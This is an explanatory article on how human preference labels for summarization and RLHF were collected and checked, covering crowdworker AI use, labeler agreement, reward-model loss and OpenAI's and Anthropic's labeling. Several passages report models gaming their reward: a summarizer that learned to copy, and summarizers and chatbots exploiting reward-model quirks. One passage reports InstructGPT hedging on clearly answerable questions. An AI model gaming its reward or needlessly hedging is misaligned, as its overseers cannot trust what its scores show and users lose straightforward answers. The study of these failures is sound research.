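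A follow-up by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found that about 30% of the work showed use of these models in a study of 161 workers recruited on Prolific. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

Workers are unusually tempted to use a chatbot when the task is writing a summary, so these figures overstate the problem for other work. Sehgal and colleagues have the best measurement so far, because they could see workers' conversations with ChatGPT. Although 68% of the workers had used it on a study at least once, they used it for only 1% of submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and the rate did not rise. The true figure could be higher, since most of these workers also used other AI services whose records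 the researchers did not have, or lower, since the sample included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

That average is less reassuring for a study with only a few judges, because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. A researcher who picked three of these workers at random would have a 14% chance of getting at least one of those heavy users, who might then supply a third of the judgments.

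AI use is also harder to detect in ratings and choices than in writing, because a score of 4 looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it. Prolific's AI detector checks only free text, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions included ratings, choices or other short fixed answers. Sehgal and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious workers across many studies, which a platform can do more easily than a researcher.

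Xu and Malkin found that the usual countermeasures against AI use have limits. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, while 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Open questions with obvious answers worked better for detecting AI use. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". But the researchers identified suspects mainly from copying and pasting and from participants' own admissions, so they could not confirm who had used AI.

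Some of these people still failed comprehension questions. On one question, 67% of suspected chatbot users answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though current chatbots got it right. The suspected users had probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest. Fully automated agents are a separate threat, but apparently a small one so far. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents.

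Researchers have no settled way of handling AI-written responses. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, and 100 of them had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed such responses. Many of the 44 had relied on unusually fast completion to spot them, which would have missed most of Xu and Malkin's suspects. More than half removed the affected data, but 14% kept at least some of it without treating it differently.

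### How often researchers take this care

Most published studies describe few of these precautions. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer machine-written texts, including summaries. They checked each paper for 20 details that another researcher would need to judge or repeat the evaluation, and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. More than half reported seven or fewer.

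| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Agreement between judges, where there were several | 51% |
| Where the judges came from (recruitment platform) | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality, such as training or a pilot | 22% |
| Filtering out bad data, for example with attention checks | 6% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

Some researchers surely took precautions and didn't mention them, and a study that uses three colleagues as judges has less need for attention checks than one that uses strangers. The reviewers' coding was also imperfect. After three weeks of training, they agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions, a score of 0.51 after correction for chance. Still, readers usually can't tell whether a paper's judges could do the work. Papers may now report agreement slightly more often. Krishna and colleagues found it in only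 12 of 33 earlier papers that used several judges for each long summary.

Before a study begins, a power analysis calculates how many judgments it needs to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose readers truly prefer one system's summaries 55% of the time. A study needs about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of finding a significant preference at the usual 5% level. The median sample in Mei and colleagues' papers was 170, at which even excellent judges would reveal the difference only about a quarter of the time.

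## How OpenAI changed its labeling between 2019 and 2020

OpenAI trained summarizers on human preferences in two projects a year apart, and its researchers described their labeling more fully than most researchers do. In both projects, labelers chose between summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and a summarizer then learned by trial and error to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A summarizer trained this way learns whatever its labelers reward, even when their choices result from shortcuts. The 2019 summarizer learned to copy from the source text, and OpenAI reorganized the labeling for the second project.

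### A summarizer that copied

For the first project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI used labelers from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The labelers read a Reddit post or news article with four summaries and picked the best one. They saw four at once so that they could judge the same number of summaries while reading fewer sources. The main model for each dataset learned from 60,000 of these choices.

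Both models became what the researchers call "smart copiers". They copied 71% of their sentences word for word when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% when summarizing news articles, although neither had a built-in copying mechanism. They varied what they copied. The news model began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:".

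The table compares the copying models with four other sources of summaries. Its figures come from the paper and from OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). To measure accuracy, the researchers read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted the summaries that made only statements the source supported. To measure preferences, they had three labelers compare summaries of each of 1,024 texts and used the majority's choice. Each cell gives the Reddit figure, then the news figure.

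| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied | Accurate, out of 30 | Labelers preferred the copying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| GPT-2 without further training | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate references | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| The same, then trained on preferences | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Human references | 1% / 3% | not checked | 96% / 84% |

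The labelers had good reason to prefer the copying model to the other three, which paraphrased badly, often swapping names or combining sentences in ways that made them false. On Reddit, even the best of those three was accurate only 11 times out of 30. This supports the researchers' first explanation, that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied a true sentence, and the labelers rewarded it by choosing that summary.

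The first explanation doesn't account for why labelers also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with that preference because they thought the human-written summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. Their second explanation was that labelers wanted to work fast and followed a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it."

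The written instructions made this rule tempting. They defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. The only fault they listed for Reddit posts was including information that doesn't appear in the text. For news, they also listed quotations that don't appear word for word in the article. A copied sentence can't have either fault, and checking for them is much quicker than deciding which points are important.

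The researchers may have judged the news labelers too harshly. When they checked the references a year later, they found serious gaps and unsupported additions in some of them. For an article about Solar Impulse 2, a solar-powered plane flying around the world, the reference said that the plane was stuck in China and was trying to prove the power of renewable energy. The copied summary explained that bad weather had grounded the plane and turned an overnight stop in Chongqing into two and a half weeks, so choosing it was reasonable. The case that labelers took a shortcut is stronger for Reddit, where the person who wrote the post also wrote the reference.

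The preference figures also came from Scale's labelers, the same workforce whose choices had trained the model. The researchers warned that such an evaluation shows only that the model has learned to produce summaries its labelers prefer. The labelers could therefore prefer the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time even if the researchers considered the model's summaries worse. Even by the labelers' standard, the training had achieved little beyond copying. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

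More labels of the same kind did not reliably help. The Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Training runs vary a lot, so this doesn't prove that the extra labels did harm, but the researchers concluded that the quality of the data was limiting their results.

### Why live collection let poor labels through

A summarizer's output changes as it trains. A reward model that has learned only from early summaries must then score a kind of text it has never seen, and its scores may be wrong. OpenAI therefore collected labels during training, using summaries from the current version of the model, and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. A formula set how many labels had to be ready at each point:

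labels needed = initial + (total − initial) × (1 − (1 − *n* / *N*)²)

Here *n* is the number of practice summaries the model had written so far and *N* is the planned total of two million. At the halfway point, the last factor is 1 − 0.25, so three quarters of the labels due during training had to be ready. If labelers fell behind, training stopped until they caught up.

According to Scale AI's case study *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week*, the project needed about 5,000 labels an hour. Scale usually had about 30 minutes to return each one. Scale AI (2019) described its problem as maintaining quality without having labelers check each other's work.

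Scale relied on hidden test questions instead. It taught the task to a few trusted labelers, using OpenAI's instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labeled. When several trusted labelers agreed on a comparison, Scale made it a benchmark. It mixed these benchmarks into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

This system could catch people who clicked at random, but it was poorly suited to catching a shortcut such as favoring copied sentences. It mainly measured agreement with the trusted labelers, and only sometimes with the researchers, so a freelancer who favored copied sentences would pass if the trusted labelers did too. The benchmarks covered only comparisons on which the trusted labelers agreed, which were probably the easier ones. They also all came from the original GPT-2, so as the trained model began to copy more, freelancers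 could in principle have told the benchmarks from the real work.

The process moved so quickly that the reward model might already have been trained on a poor labeler's choices by the time Scale identified that person. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

In an earlier version of the task, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 10, and their standards gradually shifted, a problem called labeler drift. As the model changed, labelers adjusted to the new summaries, so the same score could mean different things early and late in training. If many ratings fell on one or two values, such as 7 and 8, labelers could also get past the quality checks with simple strategies. Choosing the best of four summaries avoids the changing scale because labelers compare summaries they see at the same time, but the qualities they care about can still change.

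One accident showed how little contact there was between labelers and researchers. In a separate task, a model was learning to continue stories in a positive tone, and labelers were told to score sexually explicit text very low. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for what the labelers rejected and soon wrote only explicit text, even from innocent openings. The labelers were following their instructions but couldn't stop the run, and the researchers were asleep until it ended. The researchers later suggested giving labelers something like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to halt production.

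### The 2020 process, step by step

In the second project, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries in large batches, retraining their models on all the labels so far after each batch. Because training didn't require a continuous supply of new labels, they had time to examine the labelers' work. They also dealt with the labelers directly. They tightened the procedures during the project, but generally followed the steps in the order below.

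Before writing instructions for the other labelers, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the cases on which people disagreed. The instructions described a good summary as a shorter text that conveys the same information as the post and tries to accomplish the same purpose. They listed six criteria roughly in order of weight, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post. A copied sentence that misses the point fails this criterion even if it is true. The instructions also included an example comparison with the researchers' answer and a glossary of Reddit slang.

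**Labelers went through paid training.** OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through Upwork and the labeling services Scale AI and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged. Scale supplied labelers in both years, so a change of supplier can't fully explain the improvement. Trainees judged the same set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

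OpenAI kept only trainees who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. Hourly pay removed the direct reward for rushing, but the speed requirement still put some pressure on labelers to work quickly. Even so, the work was much slower than in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues write that the training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time. If that means 2,000 to 5,000 hours, each comparison took about two to five minutes.

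**Labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the post.** Stiennon and colleagues found that this revealed ambiguities that labelers might have missed if they had read the post first, because people who already know the story fill in what the summary leaves unclear.

The step also works against copying. In one post, a woman complained that her boyfriend was neglecting his doctorate and their relationship because of a video game, but the first two sentences only greeted Reddit and said that the couple had been happily dating for a year. Someone who reads those two sentences as a summary before seeing the post will write down that the relationship is going well, then discover that the post makes the opposite point. Merely checking whether the sentences come from the post would not reveal this problem.

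OpenAI had a single labeler judge most comparisons, to get as many labels as possible for the money. But 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could calculate how often labelers agreed and show labelers the cases where they differed. The researchers also occasionally judged some comparisons themselves to measure how often each labeler agreed with them.

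Labelers discussed difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasionally video-called individual labelers. Good labelers stayed for the whole project, and OpenAI dismissed the worst performers.

Stiennon and colleagues checked whether labelers' standards drifted over time. Most batches included comparisons between human references and summaries from a supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate references. A noticeable change in how often labelers chose the references would probably have meant that their standards had changed. The researchers found that the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

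This check is easy and sensible, but it would miss some kinds of drift. Labelers could consistently prefer reference summaries to a weak model's summaries and still change how they choose between two good ones. The baseline also changed during the project. Most of the roughly 20,000 such comparisons in the training data involve its first two versions, and only 438 involve the third. A percentage based on 438 comparisons has a margin of error of almost five points either way, enough to hide a small shift.

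### Agreement before and after

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement most thoroughly on pairs of summaries from their smaller supervised baseline. The table compares those results with the 2019 figures for Reddit. The corrected values assume that a guess is equally likely to land on any option.

| Who judged the same summaries | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
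|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% or 46% | 0.17 or 0.28 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 68.6% | 0.37 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

The first row has two values for 2019 because *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives the agreement between researchers and labelers as 46% in its main text but as 38%, with an uncertainty of 5 points, in an appendix table. The table lists 46% as the agreement between two labelers. The main text's figure for the story task also matches the table's figure for two labelers, so the researchers probably copied both numbers from the wrong row. If so, corrected agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, rather than from 0.28 as the main text's figure would imply. Agreement among the researchers hardly changed, so the task had probably not become much easier for them.

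In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The two rates have standard errors of 2 and 4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 77% is also one of the project's better results. Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, or from 0.30 to 0.70 after correction for chance. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% agreement over the whole training set, or 0.46 after correction, which is still a large improvement on 2019.

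### Careless labelers or a different standard?

Low agreement with researchers can mean that labelers make random mistakes or that they consistently want something else. As with the SummEval scores, agreement within each group helps to distinguish the two. If both groups look for the same things, the corrected agreement between them should be close to the square root of the product of the two within-group figures. For Reddit summaries in 2019, this is √(0.28 × 0.48), or 0.37, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 52%. The appendix gives a much lower figure, 38%. The labelers evidently shared criteria that the researchers did not, as one would expect if many labelers rewarded copying.

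The story task is a useful comparison because Scale also collected those labels and labelers again chose among four texts. Two labelers agreed 38% of the time and two researchers 62%. If both groups judged by the same standard, a labeler and a researcher would be expected to agree about 47% of the time, and they actually agreed 44% of the time. Labelers apparently judged how happy a story was much as the researchers did, but differed from them on what makes a good summary.

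For 2020, the same calculation gives √(0.37 × 0.46), or 0.41, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 71%. Actual agreement was higher, at 77%, so there is no sign that the labelers applied a separate standard. The difference may be chance, or the researchers may have checked easier comparisons or better labelers than average.

This argument depends on the 38% figure. If the true figure for 2019 is 46%, the shortfall is only about 6 points and could be due to chance. The calculation also treats the members of each group as interchangeable, although labelers varied a good deal in skill.

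### Why the comparison is only indicative

The change in format is one problem, because choosing among four summaries is a different task from choosing between two, even after correcting for chance, especially if one of the four is plainly terrible.

The summaries also differed. In 2019 they came from the original GPT-2 and were rarely accurate, while in 2020 they came from a larger model that had learned from human summaries. Agreement depends heavily on which summaries people compare. In the 2020 project, two labelers agreed 68.6% of the time on summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, but only about 60% of the time on summaries from the best model, where both options were usually good. Corrected for chance, agreement fell from 0.37 to 0.21, though the second figure rests on few comparisons. Low agreement measured only on the best model's summaries could therefore be mistaken for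 a decline in the labelers' work.

Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons in which the labeler or the researcher had no preference, whereas the 2019 labelers had to pick one summary every time. People are most likely to have no preference when a choice is difficult, so leaving these comparisons out raises agreement. If, for example, they made up 10% of the total, and labelers and researchers who were forced to choose would have agreed on half of them, including them would lower agreement from 77% to about 74% and the corrected value from 0.54 to 0.49.

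OpenAI selected its 2020 labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers, so some of the higher agreement comes from choosing people who already shared the researchers' standard. This hardly matters for producing labels, but it means the figures don't show how much the labelers learned from training.

### What else changed in 2020

The 2020 summaries were clearly better by OpenAI's own standard, but the labeling was only one of several things that changed:

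| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| When people labeled | During training | In batches between training runs |
| Size of the summarizer | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point | Usually GPT-2 without further training | A model trained to imitate human summaries |
| Maximum length | 75 tokens (words or parts of words) | 48 tokens |

Stiennon and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, by keeping the summarizer separate from the network that estimates how much reward to expect.

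The starting point alone could explain much of the decline in copying. In 2019, two models were trained on preferences from Scale's labelers. Afterward, the one that had first learned to imitate references copied 6% of its sentences on Reddit, compared with 71% for the one that started from the original GPT-2. In 2020, every summarizer first learned to imitate references, and preference training had no consistent effect on copying. A measure of how much of a summary's wording appears in the post in the same order fell from 49% to 46% for the larger model and rose from 49% to 53% for the smaller one. The tighter length limit may also have discouraged copying, since fewer whole sentences fit into 48 tokens.

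Ratings of texts that no model wrote are better evidence that the labelers themselves had changed, because a larger model or a different starting point can't explain a shift in those ratings. In 2019, labelers overwhelmingly preferred the opening sentences of Reddit posts to the references. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that such openings scored poorly. In three examples they published, the first two sentences of the post scored 3, 1 and 2 out of 7 for overall quality, while the references scored 6, 6 and 7.

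Other differences could explain part of the reversal. The 2019 openings usually had three sentences, and OpenAI removed very short references from the 2020 data because they tended to be bad. But the reversal is so large that the new labeling probably accounts for much of it. It is unknown which part of the labeling changes mattered most, because all the labelers got the new instructions, the training and the hourly pay, and all of them interpreted summaries first.

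In a published review of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether OpenAI had tested its claim that collecting labels in batches works better than collecting them live. OpenAI had not compared the two directly, and the earlier evidence was mixed. In 2019, labelers preferred the summarizer trained on live labels to one trained entirely on labels collected beforehand for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, but the two methods did about equally well on the story-writing tasks. A 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and others, cited in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in simulation that live and batched training performed similarly. Repeated batches are a compromise between live collection and collecting everything beforehand, since each new batch can include summaries from recent models.

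Another reviewer objected that close contact with labelers could not count as a good contribution. The researchers replied that labels are usually collected through crowdsourcing sites with little contact, and that this is a serious obstacle to training models on those labels. They conceded that methods of collecting human data are hard to test one at a time. A proper test would have given some labelers the 2019 instructions and others the 2020 training, then asked both groups the same question about the same summaries. It would have taken people's time but required no new model training.

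The 2020 labelers also judged the final models, so OpenAI still had the problem of using the same workforce to train and evaluate a model. In the main evaluation, labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to human references about 70% of the time before correction for length. This time there was a check on their judgments, which matched the researchers' in 73% of comparisons. The win rate is therefore unlikely to come from a preference that only the labelers had, as the 2019 figure of 96% apparently did, but it could still come from one they shared with the researchers.

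Stiennon and colleagues say they defined the task as writing the best possible summaries according to their own judgment, and hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. Calibration brought the labelers closer to that judgment, but this isn't evidence that Reddit's readers would share it. For tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, Stiennon and colleagues say researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard. They recommend that people from the groups a model affects help define good behavior and work as labelers.

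## Training a reward model on labels that disagree

Even after OpenAI had carefully trained its labelers, they and the researchers chose different summaries in about a quarter of comparisons. The reward model was trained on all the labels, including the mistaken ones. What it learned from the mistakes depended on whether they were random or systematic.

### The training loss

A reward model reads a text and a summary and produces a single score, *r*. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which Stiennon and colleagues calculated for each comparison from the scores of the summary the labeler preferred and the other one:

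loss = −log(sigmoid(*r*(preferred) − *r*(other)))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), turns the gap between the scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the labeler's choice. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

Suppose four labelers compare the same two summaries and three of them choose A. Each vote pushes the gap between the summaries' scores toward the chosen summary, with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model gave to that vote. Once the model gives A a 75% chance, the three votes for A push with a strength of 0.25 each and the vote for B pushes back with 0.75, so the gap stops moving. In general, the gap settles at the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers A, which is 1.10 for three votes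 out of four. An even split gives a gap of 0, whether labelers have firm but opposite tastes or have no preference and guess. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should find out how much of a preference lies behind each answer before deciding how to combine the answers.

Most of OpenAI's comparisons had only one label, so labels usually conflicted across similar pairs rather than on the same pair. If some labelers choose the longer summary and others choose the shorter one in similar cases, the reward model learns scores that compromise between the two preferences, as it would if the labelers disagreed about the same pair.

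### Random errors and shared bias

A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) separates two kinds of mistake, noise and bias. Each item has 20 numerical features, and its true quality is a weighted sum of them. A noisy judge uses the right weights but adds a random error to each comparison, while a biased judge uses the wrong weights every time.

Random errors shrink the gap that the model learns. The table shows what happens if slips reverse 20% of labelers' choices.

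| Labelers who would choose the better summary | Gap without slips | Gap with slips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better summary still scores higher in every row. With enough data, the model can rank summaries correctly as long as slips reverse fewer than half of the choices. But slips shrink large score gaps the most. A fault that 99% of people would reject, such as an obviously made-up claim, should count about twice as much as one that 90% would reject, but with the slips it counts only 1.3 times as much.

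Smaller gaps also weaken the training of the summarizer, which in OpenAI's project received this reward for each summary:

reward = *r* − *β* × log(*P*new / *P*old)

*P*new is the probability that the summarizer in training would write the summary, and *P*old is the probability that the supervised baseline would. The number *β* sets how heavily to penalize the summarizer for moving away from the baseline. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling *β*, so researchers could undo the halving of the gaps by halving *β*. Slips shrink gaps unevenly, so no single value of *β* fully corrects the shrinkage.

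A bias that labelers share is worse, because the model learns it as if it were quality. Suppose labelers choose the longer of two equally good summaries 70% of the time. The model learns a reward gap of 0.85 in favor of the longer one. If the shorter summary is better by 0.41, enough for unbiased labelers to choose it 60% of the time, the model still scores the longer one 0.44 higher. More labels from the same people would make the estimate of this bias more precise but wouldn't remove it.

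OpenAI's reward model was biased toward longer summaries. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people compared each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people preferred the edited version and how often the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored it higher.

| Effect of the edit | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
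| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |

The reward model matched people on edits that lengthened a summary but scored about 10 points lower than people on edits that shortened it. Stiennon and colleagues give slightly different figures for the shortening edits in their main text, 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the model.

Many Reddit posts ask for advice, and a smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had also learned to favor summaries that end by asking for it. On posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, it still preferred a reference summary with "What should I do?" added at the end in about two thirds of cases. The larger model made this mistake in only about a quarter of cases.

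Training reinforces whatever raises a summarizer's score, including summaries that the reward model overrates because of such errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers to score well on an early reward model, and varied how strongly they optimized for the score. Labelers liked the summaries more at first. With stronger optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement but labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

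### One label or three

Having several people judge each pair removes some random errors. In the part of OpenAI's training data with enough shared comparisons, single labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers did so 77% of the time.

Simple voting theory predicts a larger gain. If each labeler matched the researcher with a probability of 0.72 on every pair, independently of the others, the majority would match with a probability of:

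0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

Uneven difficulty could explain the whole shortfall, because voting adds little on pairs where labelers are nearly always right or close to guessing. If labelers matched the researcher 90% of the time on an easy half of the pairs and 54% on a hard half, they would still average 72%. A majority of three would match on 97% of the easy pairs and 56% of the hard ones, or 77% overall.

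Researchers also make mistakes, so even a perfect labeler would sometimes disagree with them. If errors are independent, the researchers' 73% agreement with each other suggests that each is right about 84% of the time. A labeler who agrees with a researcher on 72% of pairs would then be right on about 82%, and a majority vote of three such labelers would be right on about 92%. But that majority would agree with the researcher on only 78% of pairs, and adding more labelers could not raise agreement above 84%.

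Errors that labelers share would also reduce the gain, because a majority vote repeats them. The 77% figure alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

A majority label costs three times as much as a single one. As a rough rule, a label's value for training rises with the square of how far its accuracy exceeds 50%. If accuracy is measured by agreement with researchers, a single label exceeds 50% by 22 points and a majority label by 27. Since (27 / 22)² is about 1.5, a majority label is worth about one and a half single labels. OpenAI's decision to buy mostly single labels therefore looks right, though it did not test the alternative. In its experiments, each doubling of the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

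A reward model trained on one label per comparison can do some of the averaging that a vote would do, because it learns from thousands of similar comparisons. The table shows how often different judges agreed with a researcher on summaries from the smaller supervised baseline.

| Judge | Agreement with a researcher | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward model | 72.2% | 4.5 |
| Another researcher | 73.4% | 4.1 |
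| One labeler | 77.7% | 2.1 |
| Larger reward model | 78.0% | 3.9 |
| Majority of at least three labelers | 84.4% | 3.3 |

The larger reward model did as well as one labeler but 6 points worse than a group. That difference could be due to chance, given the standard errors. If it is real, the reward model still makes mistakes that a few people voting would avoid.

### Why discarding doubtful labels did not help

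OpenAI tried removing weak labels from its training data, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than omitting them. Excluding workers with lower agreement rates did not help either. However, OpenAI used only higher-confidence labels to choose between reward models, because errors in a test set make it harder to see which model is better.

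The same rough rule explains why removing weaker labelers gains so little. Suppose half of the labels come from people who are right 85% of the time and half from people who are right 65% of the time. Overall, 75% of the labels are right, a margin of 25 points. Keeping only the better half raises the margin to 35 points but halves the number of labels, and the two effects almost cancel (2 × 25² = 1,250, against 35² = 1,225). OpenAI's labelers probably differed less than this on the same pairs, so discarding labels would probably help even less.

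Labelers still need to be selected carefully. OpenAI had already screened its labelers, so even the weaker ones were well above chance. The calculation also assumes that errors are random, but a labeler who rewards copying, as many seem to have done in 2019, makes the same error repeatedly, and extra data can't average it out. It is better to find such labelers before they start.

Another drawback of removing low-confidence labels is that it mostly discards close comparisons, which a reward model needs more of as the summarizer improves and its summaries become harder to tell apart.

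### Mixing easy and hard comparisons

Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested what close comparisons contribute to reward model training in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used pairs of summaries from OpenAI's data that more than one person had judged. For one pair, about a road trip across the US, 11 labelers chose one summary and 11 chose the other. For another, about a woman dating a married man, all 22 labelers chose the same summary.

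They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced mix and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The mixed set produced the most accurate model and the low-agreement set clearly the least accurate. They also compared the models' scores with the SummEval experts' ratings, using Kendall's tau:

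| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The poor result for low-agreement pairs is expected given the loss. When labelers split evenly, the correct reward gap between the summaries is 0, but a single label arbitrarily favors one of them. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that high-agreement pairs have the opposite problem, since one summary is so much better that the model can learn to pick it by superficial features.

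The evidence for that second claim is weaker. The random and mixed sets had nearly the same make-up, yet they scored 0.69 and 0.35 on consistency. If two similar samples can differ that much, the mixed set's lead over the high-agreement set on coherence and relevance could also be due to chance in sampling. The test comparisons were a random sample too, so they resembled the mixed and random training sets more than the others.

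Gooding and Mansoor also used each reward model to train a small summarizer. The mixed set again gave the best result and the low-agreement set the worst, but these results are ROUGE scores, which predict human preferences poorly.

### Labelers for the first assistants

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI next used preference labels to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows users' instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at recognizing harmful output.

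Labelers ranked four to nine responses in each ranking, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all rankings together, the reward model overfitted, because pairs from the same ranking repeat the same responses and the same labeler's opinion of them. OpenAI solved this by processing each ranking as a unit and averaging the loss over its pairs.

The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test and used only for evaluation, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test apparently did not select for agreement on ordinary comparisons, though it was not meant to.

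OpenAI also checked how much its reward model depended on which labelers it was trained on. It divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of their own labelers 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time, so most of what they had learned carried over to other labelers.

The check could not reveal a bias that came from the instructions, because all five groups had followed the same ones. InstructGPT often hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. OpenAI's researchers suspected that they had partly caused this by telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

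Anthropic selected labelers by a different standard for the chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It began with US Mechanical Turk workers who had the Master's qualification. About 20 of them supplied roughly 80% of the data, and Anthropic chose which of these to keep mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations with the model were. It assumed that workers who did well on both would also be better judges, and hoped that varied data from many conversations would make up for less checking.

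Anthropic left out comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference. Even so, workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correcting for chance. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as expected if it had averaged out some of the workers' random errors.

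Errors that workers shared were harder to remove. Workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. The reward model also strongly preferred a confident but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections to an admission of ignorance. This may be partly because Anthropic's researchers wrote both of those responses, which therefore differed from the model-written text in the training data.

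In another experiment, Anthropic divided its comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained chatbots to score well on the first reward model. At first both reward models gave the chatbots similar scores. Later the second model gave them lower scores than the first, a sign that the chatbots were exploiting quirks of the first. But if all the workers liked broken links, both reward models would learn that preference, and comparing their scores would not reveal it.

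### Agreement by design

Later projects tried several ways of getting more consistent labels, including asking narrower questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of comparisons when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

Another approach is to have labelers resolve their disagreements. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, employed 29 full-time annotators with bachelor's degrees. Two people judged each item independently and had to reach 90% agreement. If they fell short, they discussed the case and followed written guidelines instead of their personal judgment. They referred serious disputes to the developers. Each annotator completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day, or one every 12 minutes.

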